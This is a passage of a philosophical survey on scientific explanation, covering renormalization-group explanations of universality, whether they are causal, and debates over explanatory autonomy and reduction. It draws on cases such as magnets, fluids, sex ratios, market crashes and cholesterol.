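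The regress is harder to answer. Batterman and Rice could say that the explanation may stop once it has shown why the differences between the systems don't matter, because that was the question. They would then have to give up their demand for an explanation of why fluids share conservation and symmetry. This would do little damage to their account, since the demand was its weakest part.

### What the behaviour depends on

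Povich offers a broader common features account, which he calls the generalized ontic conception. On an ontic conception, how good an explanation is depends on how it relates to things in the world, not on how well it leads us to expect the phenomenon it explains. In his dissertation, *Model and World* (2017), he holds that a model explains a phenomenon if and only if it gives approximately true information about the structures on which the phenomenon depends. We can use such information to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

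Some of these structures are causes, but Povich thinks others are not. For example, an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as the three-quarters power of its body mass. One explanation is that the power is three-quarters because bodies have three dimensions, and it would be two-thirds for a body with two. No experimenter can change how many dimensions an animal has, but the power still depends on that number.

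For Povich, the RG is a method for finding which features matter, and the lattice gas explains because it represents those features accurately. His account gives the model a sensible role in explaining a single fluid. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, because the height doesn't depend on it. Likewise, the flow of water depends on the water's own symmetry, not on anything in the lattice gas, which only gives us information about that dependence.

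Povich also says that these models represent all and only the relevant features, which is hard to establish, as the sex ratio shows. Like Batterman and Rice, he names only the cost of sons and daughters for Fisher's model, so Hamilton's wasps are a counterexample to his list too. He could add the mating system, but a biologist discovers that it belongs on the list by varying the features left off and checking whether the ratio changes. Batterman and Rice recommend this kind of survey.

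Povich's explanation of the rolling includes both the objects' shared shape and the fact that their other properties are irrelevant. He therefore agrees with Batterman and Rice that irrelevance belongs in the explanation. They disagree about whether the explanation must also include the reason those properties are irrelevant.

### Magnets, fluids and brass

Rodriguez accepts that Lange and Reutlinger are partly right and asks what is still special about critical phenomena. He compares them with two familiar models that rest on different kinds of analogy.

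The ideal gas model rests on a physical analogy between the molecules of a gas and imaginary particles that never interact. Real molecules differ in mass and in a quantum property called spin. These differences don't matter when the gas is warm and dilute, but they do at low temperatures. For example, at 2.17 kelvin helium-4 becomes superfluid, but helium-3, which has a different spin, does not.

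The harmonic oscillator model relies on a formal analogy, in which two systems obey the same equation even though their parts have nothing in common. A pendulum making small swings and a simple electric circuit both oscillate with a period of 2π/ω. For a pendulum of length l, ω² is g/l, and for a circuit with inductance L and capacitance C, it is 1/(LC).

Rodriguez argues that the explanation of critical phenomena combines a physical analogy with a formal one. The Ising model starts from a crude physical analogy with the atoms of a magnet. The renormalization group (RG) then shows that most of the model's microscopic assumptions don't affect the critical exponents, which justifies a formal analogy with systems that aren't magnets. These include fluids and alloys such as brass, where two kinds of atom alternate regularly at low temperatures and mix at random at high ones. The order in the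 alloy fades with the same exponent β. Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that magnetization varies with temperature much as a fluid's density does, but he had only the formal analogy. Rodriguez calls the combination an "explicative loop", because physicists use microscopic assumptions to show that most microscopic details don't matter.

This describes the physicists' reasoning well, but it is less effective against Lange. Rodriguez argues that the Ising model's grid and interaction strengths are indispensable because the calculation starts from them, even though they don't affect the exponents. But a calculation that started from other strengths would give the same exponents, so it isn't obvious that these features belong in the explanation. He also points out that physicists have no rule for choosing the order parameter of a new system. The regularity of the atoms in brass doesn't physically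 resemble a difference in density, so the shared feature is very abstract, though systems can share abstract features. The loop also has the gap that Franklin found between the Ising model and water.

Rodriguez is more persuasive about where the RG is needed. If we take the universality class for granted, shared features are enough to explain why one fluid has its exponents, but not why systems with no microscopic resemblance have the same exponents. He limits this claim to critical phenomena.

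When that is what needs explaining, Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features is incomplete. The list can't show that nothing else matters, and in the cases of the wasps and the table-tennis ball, something else did matter. But they haven't shown that an explanation can do without accurate representation. If the RG calculation is correct, it is true of real magnets that an eighth-power term in their energy would not change their exponents. Povich's account could include truths of this kind alongside truths about what the exponents do depend on. Goldenfeld, whose idea of a minimal model Batterman and Rice adopted, also describes such models as accurate. He writes that they give the right numbers for the onset of turbulence in certain flows because they belong to the same universality class.

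## Is an explanation built on irrelevance a causal explanation?

Many philosophers think that explaining an event means saying what caused it. In 2000, Batterman argued that the renormalization group (RG) explains universality without identifying causes. He thought a causal explanation would have to fully describe how each fluid or magnet works, but the RG discards most of that detail.

Reutlinger agrees that the explanation is noncausal but rejects the argument that leaving out detail is enough to make it so. Economists explain a rise in price without describing the biology of buyers and sellers, and their explanation still cites causes. Reutlinger therefore gives a different reason for calling the explanation noncausal.

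### Sharing out strawberries

Reutlinger starts from an example of Marc Lange's. A father tries to share 23 strawberries equally among his three children without cutting any, but fails. The fact that 23 is not divisible by three explains the failure. His wish to be fair and the movements of his hands are causes, but we take them for granted when we ask why he failed. Ross gives a similar example from genetics. DNA has four kinds of base, and cells read them three at a time, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible "words".

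Reutlinger thinks the RG explanation works in much the same way. It begins with each system's Hamiltonian, a formula for its energy that represents how its parts interact. He counts this as causal information. But when we ask why two systems with different Hamiltonians have the same critical exponents, we take the Hamiltonians as given. The answer comes from renormalizing them until both approach the same fixed point.

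Reutlinger uses an everyday notion of causation, in which a cause is an event that comes before its effect, and the effect depends on the cause but not the other way round. A renormalization step connects one formula with another, and formulas don't happen before or after each other. He adds that neither formula depends on the other, because both represent the same fluid. This is a little too strong, since averaging loses detail and nobody can recover the first formula from the second. But being one-way doesn't make the step causal, just as squaring a number isn't causal even though it is also one-way (3 and −3 both give 9).

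If the RG cites no causes, Reutlinger needs to say why it explains anything. Emily Sullivan's *Universality Caused* (2019) quotes his answer that the RG shows what the behaviour depends on. With a suitably different Hamiltonian, a system would have flowed to another fixed point and belonged to another universality class.

Rice makes a similar case for optimality models such as Parker's model of dung flies. The calculation describes none of the events through which the flies evolved. It relies on the fact that a minute spent copulating can't also be spent searching for mates. Rice doubts that anyone could intervene on this trade-off, even in principle. He also notes that James Woodward, who developed the interventionist account of causation, allowed for noncausal explanations that describe how things would have been different but not what an intervention would do.

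The trade-off involves some quantities that could change, such as the 156 minutes a male spends searching and guarding, although Rice is right that nobody can make it possible to spend the same minute twice. If the fertilization curve levels off exponentially, doubling the 156 minutes raises the best copulation time from 41 minutes to about 50. Flies that had to search for longer should therefore evolve to copulate for longer, which makes search time look like a cause. Rice would reply that the causes in a real population are too entangled for anyone to change one by itself. That is a serious difficulty for experimenters, but it affects many things that biologists call causes.

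### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens thinks that explanations that leave out detail are still causal, because of what they leave in. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his procedure for finding difference-makers, which starts from the causal influences that physics describes. Suppose a red rock weighing 0.4 kilograms hits a window at 15 metres per second, and the window breaks. Suppose also that any impact of more than 20 joules would break it. The procedure then goes as follows:

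1. Write down true statements about the causes from which it follows that the window broke. The derivation must run from causes to effect. The statements might give the rock's colour, mass and speed, the strength of the glass and the faint pull of the Moon.
2. Delete whatever the derivation doesn't need. The colour and the Moon go.
3. Make the remaining statements as unspecific as the derivation allows. The rock's mass and speed give it 45 joules of energy, but "the rock hit the glass with more than 20 joules" is enough.
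4. Stop before the statements cover physically unrelated processes. "Either a rock hit the glass hard enough or a sonic boom shook it" would still imply that the window broke, but Strevens doesn't allow it, because the two processes have too little in common physically.

Strevens calls the last restriction cohesion. The final description is a less specific version of the description of causes in the first step, so it still describes causes.

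Strevens's *Depth* (2008) treats idealizations the same way. Collisions between molecules make no difference to whether a gas obeys Boyle's law, under which halving the volume doubles the pressure. A model can therefore falsely assume that molecules never collide without misrepresenting anything that matters to the law.

Strevens also applies his account to equilibrium explanations. A ball released at the lip of a basin comes to rest at the bottom. Strevens considers the equilibrium explanation causal because it includes the information that the ball started somewhere on the lip and took one of the paths down. Rice replies that if this information about the ball's history explained the outcome, more of it should explain the outcome better. But Strevens's procedure would delete the exact starting point, since the derivation works without it. Rice also finds it informative that the ball would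 have reached the bottom from anywhere on the lip. Strevens can agree, because his derivation holds for every point on the lip.

Like this procedure, the RG discards whatever makes no difference, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about treating them as the same. The first concerns cohesion. Water and iron seem at least as different physically as a rock and a sonic boom, so it is unclear whether Strevens could allow one explanation to cover both. The second is whether a procedure that starts with causes could end with something noncausal. For a single magnet this seems unlikely, since "many spins in three dimensions, each affecting its neighbours" still describes interacting parts. The procedure is harder to apply to the similarity between a magnet and a fluid, because it starts from the causes of an event and the similarity isn't an event.

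### Sullivan's answers

Sullivan argues that nobody has given a good reason to call the RG explanation noncausal, though she does not try to prove that it is causal. She adopts Reutlinger's everyday notion of a cause. In her view, an explanation is noncausal only if the part mainly responsible for its success has no "causal tether", that is, doesn't represent causes. Newton's laws are mathematical, but they have a causal tether when we use them to explain why one billiard ball moves after another hits it. She grants for the sake of argument that the arithmetic in the strawberry example has no causal tether.

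Batterman's reason is that the RG ignores causal detail. Sullivan gives the same reply as Reutlinger and extends it to explanations that cover several systems. When a plane speeds up for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin drifts forward, and so would a hydrogen balloon. The air pressure becomes higher at the back of the cabin than at the front, which pushes anything lighter than air forward. This explanation of why both balloons behave alike is plainly causal. It would also pass an interventionist test, since a balloon filled with a gas much heavier than air would drift backward.

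Reutlinger's reason was that renormalization steps are not events in time. Sullivan replies that this is true of any abstraction and that what matters is whether the result still represents causes. The renormalized Hamiltonian does, because it describes the same interactions on a larger scale. Strevens's procedure supports her, since deleting "red" from the description of the rock isn't an event in the rock's history either, yet the explanation stays causal. However, nobody cites that deletion to explain why the window broke, whereas the way the differences shrink is a large part of the RG explanation of universality.

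The remaining reason is that the explanation depends on how possible systems flow through a whole space of them, rather than on the causes at work in any one system. Sullivan compares this with weather forecasting. Forecasters consult several models that emphasize different factors, and comparing the models doesn't make their explanations noncausal. The analogy seems weak, because the forecasters' models all represent the same atmosphere, while the RG covers water, magnets and countless systems that nobody has made, and the explanation depends on their flowing to the same place.

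Sullivan also points out that the strawberry explanation would hold whatever the laws of physics were, while the RG explanation would not. This is true of the RG explanation as a whole, but the strawberry explanation also depends on a contingent fact, that the father has 23 strawberries and not 24. In both cases, contingent facts determine whether the mathematics applies, and the result then follows from the mathematics.

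### A cause of market crashes

*Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall 2017) discusses a model that seems to belong on both sides of the dispute. Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette published the model in 2000 to explain why stock markets sometimes crash without any outside shock. Its traders form a network, and each is either buying or selling, like a spin that points up or down. They tend to copy their neighbours, and in a crash many of them suddenly sell.

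The model also contains a hazard rate, which measures how likely a crash is at each moment if one hasn't happened yet. Investors will hold a riskier asset only if they expect its price to rise faster, so the price grows with the accumulated hazard. Johansen and colleagues assumed that the hazard rate follows a power law near the critical time, when a crash is most likely, much as a magnet's sensitivity to an outside field does near its critical temperature. To match the price swings that precede real crashes, they added oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. For example, successive peaks might come eight, four and two months before it.

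Oscillations like these typically arise when a network looks the same only at certain magnifications, for instance at every doubling of the scale. Networks in which some traders influence far more people than others can behave like this. Near the critical time, copying spreads from traders to groups of traders to the whole market, so a tiny disturbance can set off a crash.

Jhun and colleagues call this a minimal model in Batterman and Rice's sense, because it is a caricature with infinitely many traders and because many different networks would produce the same pattern. They also consider its explanation of crashes causal in the interventionist sense. If the network reaches the state in which copying spreads at every scale, a crash becomes likely, and changing the network would prevent it. A regulator might do this by blocking the flow of information between certain major banks. Halting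 trade after a sharp fall, as the New York Stock Exchange does, might not help, because it slows trading without changing the network and may even signal to everyone at once that the market is in trouble.

The analogy with magnets is only partial, because crashes don't share a critical exponent. The exponents for 1987 and 1997 differ by less than 5%, but the one for 1929 is substantially different, and 88 years of Dow Jones data show no typical value. So Jhun and colleagues say that crashes form a universality class only in the loose sense of sharing a pattern of oscillations. They also set aside doubts about the evidence for the model to ask what it would explain if it were right. The case is therefore better evidence that a minimal model can give a causal explanation than that copying caused the crash of 1929.

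They also do not claim that the explanation of universality is causal. They think the model can explain both why markets crash and why such different markets show the same kind of oscillations beforehand. They consider the first explanation causal, but side with Batterman and Reutlinger on the second. They add that the Ising model can also be used in both ways. It can causally explain why a magnet has a critical transition at all, although physicists have been more interested in why so many transitions are alike.

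### Three facts about magnets and sons

The same distinction helps with the wider dispute, although it takes three facts to cover all the cases:

| | Magnets | Sex ratio | Could an intervention change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the behaviour in one system | Neighbouring spins affect one another as the magnet warms | Parents in one population have more grandchildren through the rarer sex | Yes |
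| What would alter the behaviour | Dimension and symmetry | The cost of a son compared with a daughter | Often |
| Why different systems end up alike | Most differences shrink under renormalization | The rarer sex must have more offspring on average | No |

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the facts in the first row are causal. Some philosophers doubt that fundamental physics contains any causes, but Reutlinger and Sullivan both set that doubt aside.

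Whether the second row is causal depends on what one means by a cause. In the everyday sense, causes are events, so being three-dimensional is hardly one. On the interventionist account it can be, because an experimenter should be able to change a magnetic material's exponents by making it into a film a few atoms thick. Changing the resources needed to raise a son should likewise change the sex ratio. Povich's example of an animal's three dimensions allows no such experiment, so the same kind of feature can be a cause in one system and not in another.

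Nobody can intervene on the facts in the third row. Changing a magnet's atoms changes where it starts in the space of possible systems, but not where the flow leads from any given point. Similarly, if every child has one father and one mother, no experiment could give the more common sex the higher average number of children. Reutlinger seems right that these facts are mathematical.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which fact needs explaining. If we ask why one magnet loses its magnetization the way it does, the first two rows are enough, and Strevens and Sullivan can reasonably call the answer causal. If we ask why a magnet and a fluid have the same exponent, we need the third row too. Sullivan blames part of the dispute on this ambiguity. She complains that Juha Saatsi and Reutlinger, in a 2018 paper, ask how the shared behaviour follows from the laws of statistical mechanics.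 Their answer is mathematical, but the question almost requires that.

Even after we agree on the question, a philosopher who thinks that all explanations are causal could say that the mathematics only helps us discover which features make a difference. That may be true for one magnet, but it is less convincing for the match between magnets and fluids, because the shrinking of their differences is why those differences don't affect the exponent. The mathematics also isn't enough by itself. Water must flow to the Ising fixed point, and whether it does depends on how its molecules interact.

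The explanation of the match needs both a causal part and a mathematical part. Reutlinger defines an explanation as noncausal if it contains even one noncausal element that ensures its success. Sullivan objects that this definition is too broad if "ensures" only means "is necessary for". To explain why all ravens are black, we need to say both that they all have a certain property and how their genes produce the colour. Having a property isn't by itself a cause, but few people would call the explanation noncausal.

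## Are higher-level causal explanations independent of lower-level ones?

A magnet loses its magnetization because of what its atoms do, and a sex ratio changes because of what happens to particular animals and their genes. Almost nobody in this debate thinks that the higher level could change while every lower-level fact stayed the same. Yet philosophers often call higher-level explanations autonomous. Some mean that lower-level detail makes no further difference once we know the higher-level cause. Others make the much stronger claim that nobody could derive the higher-level explanation from the lower-level theory.

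### A pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at every shade of red and at no other colour. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. We could say that it pecked because the target was scarlet, or because the target was red. Yablo prefers "red" because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it gives enough detail to account for the pecking and no more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, sets out Yablo's definition, which for "red" comes to two tests:

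- If the target had been some colour other than red, the pigeon would not have pecked.
- If the target had been a shade of red other than scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked.

"Scarlet" fails the matching version of the first test, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. "Coloured" fails the second, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue one.

Woodward considers it incomplete, but not false, to say that the target's scarlet colour caused the pigeon to peck. Scarlet is a difference-maker, because changing the target from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pecking. But the claim leaves out what happens with other reds.

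Turning this into a general rule is surprisingly hard. Woodward had earlier proposed, roughly, that the values of a well-chosen cause variable should match the values of its effect, so that every difference in the cause makes a difference to the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objected with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the match is perfect, but the variable doesn't cover maroon or navy. Woodward accepted the objection and now says that, among true causal claims about the same effect, we should prefer the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on.

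Franklin-Hall also argued that such rules favour causes that are too broad. Suppose tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its brain also makes it peck. The most complete cause would then seem to be "a red target or a tickle or a stimulated brain", which covers every case but explains very little. Woodward replies that lumping these causes together loses information. A blindfold would stop the colour from having an effect but not the tickling, and only a description that keeps the causes separate can represent this.

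Under the revised proportionality rule, a complete chart marking every shade "peck" or "no peck" shows how pecking depends on color just as fully as "red" does. The rule therefore permits the coarser description but doesn't favor it over a finer one that comes with such a chart.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward's explanation of why we can often leave out the finer description is that its details are conditionally irrelevant. Let X be a higher-level variable, Y a lower-level one and E the effect. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if all of the following hold:

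1. Some interventions on X change E.
2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. Once an intervention has fixed X, no further intervention on Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

Suppose the lower-level state y determines both the higher-level value g(y) and the effect f(y). The third condition is then that f(y) = f(y′) whenever g(y) = g(y′), so any two lower-level states with the same higher-level value have the same effect. Causal abstraction, a formal method for comparing simple and detailed models, builds on a similar idea.

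This condition is stronger than multiple realizability, which requires only that some different lower-level states have the same higher-level value, not that they also have the same effects.

A thin gas in a sealed tank comes close to meeting the condition. Heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10%, whether the heat comes from a flame, an electric coil or sunlight. The pressure depends on the speeds of the molecules, which heating raises, but at a given temperature it hardly depends on which molecules are moving fast, or even what kind they are. Helium atoms weigh a seventh as much as nitrogen molecules and move about 2.6 times as fast at the same temperature. They hit the walls more often but less hard, and an equal number of them produces the same pressure.

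Woodward calls this example almost but not quite true. If every molecule happened to be in the left half of the tank, the pressure on the right-hand wall would briefly be zero at the same temperature. With only 100 molecules, the chance of this is about one in a million trillion trillion, and a real tank contains far more. Woodward says the exceptions have measure zero, which is a little too strong for cases like this one, but an engineer can safely ignore them.

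### Two kinds of cholesterol

Other higher-level variables give poor causal explanations. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes the disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. In a second version with different numbers, only the total matters.

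| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, first version | Risk of heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, "raise total cholesterol from low to medium" has no single effect on the risk. Raising HDL cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, while raising LDL doubles it to 80%. Medium total cholesterol is multiply realizable, but the difference between its two realizations is not conditionally irrelevant, because it still affects the risk when total cholesterol is held fixed.

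Ordinary research methods could easily miss this. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Among people with a medium total, those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by eight to three, so a survey would find that 61% of the whole group have heart disease. But a treatment that moved everyone to a medium total in the same way would produce a rate of 10% or 80%, not 61%. A randomized trial would measure only the rate that its own drug or diet produced, and its results wouldn't show that another treatment with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on heart disease.

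In the second version, a medium total means a 30% risk of heart disease whichever combination of the two components produces that total, so a doctor could ignore the components when predicting heart disease. The same is not true of the other disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone and affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. Setting the total to medium still has no single effect on that disease. Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on what is being explained as well as on the higher-level variable.

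Real HDL may not protect the heart as the example supposes. *A Comprehensive Review of the Genetics of Dyslipidemias* reports that drugs that raise HDL cholesterol have so far shown no such protection, and that genetic studies have given mixed results. But even if HDL had no effect, total cholesterol would still be a poor variable, because raising it would be harmful only if the increase came from LDL.

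### Better, or only no worse?

Conditional irrelevance supports a modest kind of autonomy. Woodward claims that explaining the pressure by the temperature is no worse than explaining it by the molecules, even for someone who could do the molecular calculation. He doesn't claim that it is better.

Brad Weslake argued in 2010 that a higher-level explanation can be better than a lower-level one because it also covers physically impossible systems. For example, the ideal gas law would hold in a world that obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics. Woodward answers that the law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this adds nothing to our understanding of gases. He thinks the important facts are that the law follows from a few general features of the mechanics and that our world's mechanics has those features.

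Franklin-Hall argues that, by the interventionist's own standard, higher-level explanations are always poorer because they mention fewer of the things on which the effect depends. Woodward replies that if a detail is conditionally irrelevant, the effect no longer depends on it once the higher-level cause is given, so leaving it out omits nothing relevant. He also counts only explanations that somebody has actually produced. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred, although he had helped to create the theory that describes electrons. On Woodward's view, an explanation existed only once John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had shown what superconductivity depends on.

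The first reply seems stronger than the second. Franklin-Hall asks what would be true if we had no limitations, and Woodward mostly declines to consider that question in his second reply. The first reply would still hold, since even a person with unlimited powers of calculation would find that rearranging the molecules at a fixed temperature almost never changes the pressure.

The modest kind of autonomy comes in degrees. Woodward expects that facts about neurons affect much of our behaviour even after we fix every psychological variable, and in those cases he prefers an explanation that mixes the two levels. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, compares a science to a self-governing region that still depends on the state for trade and money. Biology depends on quantum mechanics, because atoms that obeyed classical physics would be unstable and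 organisms would not exist. Still, the discovery of quantum mechanics did not overturn the study of migrating wildebeest. Robertson argues that physics is relevant to the wildebeest, but most of its details become irrelevant given the facts ecologists already use.

### Does irrelevance rule out reduction?

Robertson holds that this kind of autonomy is compatible with reduction, and the gas example supports her view. Physicists derive the gas's pressure from the collisions of its molecules with the walls, and the derivation shows that only the number of molecules, their average energy of motion and the volume matter. They can therefore use a lower-level theory to prove that most lower-level details are irrelevant.

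Reduction in this sense doesn't make the higher-level explanation redundant. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the physical state of a person's brain is enough to produce an action, the person's beliefs and desires seem to contribute nothing to causing it. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) responds that, for explanations of statistical patterns, a lower-level account replaces a higher-level one only if it explains the same contrast over the same range of conditions and at the same grain, though it needn't use the same vocabulary. A simulation of one tank of gas at 300 kelvin would fail a requirement like this because it wouldn't show how pressure varies with temperature. A general derivation from mechanics could meet it.

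James Ladyman and Don Ross defend a more ambitious view in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They think that fundamental physics contains no causes, an idea that goes back to Bertrand Russell, but that the other sciences discover causal facts. They call these facts explanatorily emergent, meaning that fundamental physics can't explain them. In *Are causal facts really explanatorily emergent?*, Reutlinger (2017) reconstructs their argument from two premises. The first is that the renormalization group (RG) explains an important aspect of higher-level causal facts, their universality. The second is that RG explanations are not reductive.

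Reutlinger accepts that causes exist only at higher levels, but he rejects the second premise because he thinks we should understand RG explanations as reductive. They start from each system's Hamiltonian and apply the laws of statistical mechanics, and if that counts as reduction, the argument fails.

The first premise also looks too broad. Physicists have RG explanations for critical exponents, but nobody has one for the fact that smoking causes cancer. Even if RG explanations were irreducible, it wouldn't follow that most causal facts in medicine or economics are irreducible too.

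### Infinite systems and finite kettles

Batterman thinks that RG explanations resist reduction because they need infinite systems. Physicists usually define a phase transition, such as boiling, by a singularity, a point where some quantity jumps or becomes infinite. They calculate the properties of a magnet from a sum with a term e^(−E/T) for each possible state, where E is the state's energy and T is the temperature in suitable units. Each term varies smoothly with temperature. A magnet with finitely many spins has finitely many states, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so a singularity can appear only if the magnet has infinitely many spins.

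The fixed point raises the same difficulty. Grouping spins into blocks b spins wide makes the correlation length b times shorter, measured in the new spacing. At a fixed point the correlation length must stay the same, so it must be either zero or infinite. The critical exponents come from the fixed point where it is infinite, but real samples are finite, so their correlation length can't be. A magnet one centimetre wide is about 33 million atoms across, so repeatedly doubling the block width reduces it to a single block after 25 steps.

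Batterman concludes that the theory of atoms can't explain critical phenomena by itself, though he accepts that it is right about what fluids are made of. Margaret Morrison goes further, arguing that only the RG can explain universal behaviour, that the fixed point requires the infinite limit, and that what happens in finite systems is in many ways irrelevant.

Butterfield thinks that reduction and emergence are compatible. He follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel, for whom reducing a theory means deducing it, or something close to it, from another theory with the help of suitable definitions. He defines emergence as strikingly new behaviour. Even if this behaviour appears only in an infinite limit, physicists can still deduce it by taking the limit. He adds that the limit isn't physically real, but that a weaker version of the new behaviour is real and already appears in finite systems.

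A toy magnet illustrates both points. Suppose that N spins always point the same way as each other, all up or all down, in a magnetic field h, measured in suitable units. Their average magnetization is

m = tanh(Nh)

which is a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. With ten spins, reversing a field of 0.01 changes the magnetization only from −0.1 to 0.1. With 1,000 spins, it changes from almost exactly −1 to almost exactly 1. The slope of the curve at zero field is N, so it is finite for every finite magnet and infinite only in the limit. But with 10²⁰ spins the whole change takes place over a range of fields so narrow that no instrument could tell it from a jump.

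This helps to explain why a finite kettle can boil. In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) point out that most replies of this kind concern why phase transitions occur, whereas Batterman and Morrison also appeal to the explanation of why such different systems have the same critical exponents. Saatsi and Reutlinger therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that nobody can explain universality without mentioning fixed points, and ask whether this threatens reductionism.

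They think not, because on their account a good explanation shows how the thing it explains would have been different if something else had been different. The RG shows that a system's exponents would have been different if the system had had a different number of dimensions, a different symmetry or interactions with a sufficiently different range. Finite systems have all these features. Nobody uses the RG to say what would have happened if the fixed point had been different, so the fixed point isn't one of the things the exponents depend on. Physicists need it to do the calculation and to say what the members of a universality class have in common, but using it doesn't commit them to the existence of anything infinite.

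The numbers for a real magnet support this. In the rough calculation for three dimensions, each doubling of the block size halves an eighth-power term in the energy. In a centimetre-wide magnet at its critical temperature, 25 doublings would shrink the term by a factor of about 33 million. The term reaches zero only in the infinite limit, but what remained would be too small for any experiment to detect.

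This is a good answer to Morrison, who draws a conclusion about what exists from the need for fixed points. Batterman's claim was about explanation, and Saatsi and Reutlinger admit that they haven't settled it. One could still ask for an explanation, in terms of atoms alone, of why the space of possible systems has fixed points, though they doubt that this demand is clear. Nobody could cross all seven bridges of eighteenth-century Königsberg exactly once in a single walk, and explaining why requires a concept from the mathematics of networks that isn't part of the physics of stone and timber. If needing a new concept is enough to make an explanation irreducible, then irreducible explanations are very common, and critical phenomena aren't a special case.

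### Explaining the irrelevance from below

In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin argues that the renormalization group (RG) explanation is reducible but that we should keep it anyway. He calls an explanation reducible if lower-level facts account for each dependence it describes and justify whatever it leaves out. Reducing the RG explanation therefore requires explaining why critical systems are scale-invariant, meaning that they look statistically the same at different magnifications. The RG can discard so much detail because it assumes scale invariance, and Franklin complains that earlier reductionists, including Saatsi and Reutlinger, paid too little attention to this assumption.

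The power laws near a critical point are scale-invariant. Suppose a fluid's distance from its critical temperature quadruples. With an exponent of 0.326, the density difference grows by a factor of 4^0.326, or about 1.57, whether the starting distance is a tenth of a degree or a thousandth. An exponential law lacks this property, since e^x grows 4.5-fold when x quadruples from 0.5 to 2 but more than three-million-fold when x quadruples from 5 to 20.

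Franklin explains the invariance from below, in terms of the molecules in a fluid. Turning a kilogram of water into steam at 100 degrees Celsius takes about 2.3 million joules, mostly because the molecules have to break away from their neighbours. This latent heat shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at the critical point, where the molecules have enough kinetic energy to match the energy that binds them. The fluid also becomes extremely easy to compress. With nothing to stop a bubble from growing, the fluid contains bubbles of every size, which scatter so much light that an otherwise clear fluid turns milky white. This is called critical opalescence. For the fluid to look alike at every scale, it must have zero latent heat as well as being very compressible. Water boiling at 100 degrees is also very compressible in this sense, but it isn't scale-invariant because its latent heat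 isn't zero.

A real fluid is scale-invariant only over a limited range, since no bubble can be smaller than a molecule or larger than the container. Franklin treats the exact invariance of the fixed point as an approximation that makes the mathematics manageable. He uses John Norton's distinction between approximating the properties of finite systems and describing a separate, infinite system. For example, a fair lottery with N tickets gives each ticket a chance of 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. We can approximate each ticket's chance as zero in a very large lottery without believing in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets.

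Franklin would keep the higher-level explanation because it is simpler, covers more systems and holds up better when the details change. The bubble mechanism applies to fluids. A magnet has no latent heat of vaporization, so something else must make it scale-invariant, and Franklin accepts that the mechanism may differ between kinds of system. He anticipates the objection that only a process common to all the systems could explain their shared behaviour. But he explains the matching exponents by the systems' shared features and the RG, and uses the separate mechanisms to show that the RG applies to each system.

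Franklin's division of labour seems right, although he hasn't completed the reduction. He admits that his argument about bubbles is heuristic and would be difficult to make quantitative. He also assumes that lower-level facts can explain the symmetry and dimension that the members of a class share. His remaining disagreement with Batterman is partly about what "reducible" means. Both deny that deriving each system's behaviour from the bottom up can explain universality.

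Morita instead distinguishes emergence from reduction by how we explain critical phenomena. He considers them emergent when we use the RG, because nothing in the descriptions of the separate materials shows that they belong together, but not when we approximate them with van der Waals's equation. A reductionist seems to have little reason to object to this kind of emergence, since it is a feature of the explanation and not of the fluid.

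### Could a complete record replace the higher level?

In the introduction to *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson report that most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanation need not be the most fundamental one. The contributors disagree about much else. Angela Potochnik argues for giving up the idea of levels, while others defend levels as real features of the world. The editors also stress that many explanations cross levels. For example, the decay of one atom can set off an explosive chain reaction. The amount and shape of the uranium may not be enough to explain why the explosion happened when it did, so we may have to mention the atom.

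Sticker (2026), in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, defends higher levels more strongly than Woodward does. He calls a higher-level description a projection. It groups lower-level states together, ignores the differences within each group, and so makes a pattern visible. Since anyone can group things arbitrarily, he proposes three tests for whether the pattern is a real feature of the world:

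- It survives changes of description that nobody chose in order to preserve it.
- It shows up in models that are built in different ways.
- It supports predictions about interventions and conditions outside the original evidence.

Temperature passes all three tests, according to Sticker. It appears in thermodynamics, statistical mechanics and RG analyses, and it allows predictions far beyond the experiments that first established its laws. Total cholesterol, in Spirtes and Scheines's first version, fails the third test because nobody can predict what changing it would do. The tests give the same results as conditional irrelevance in these two cases. They are looser, though, and it isn't always clear when two models are different enough for their agreement to count.

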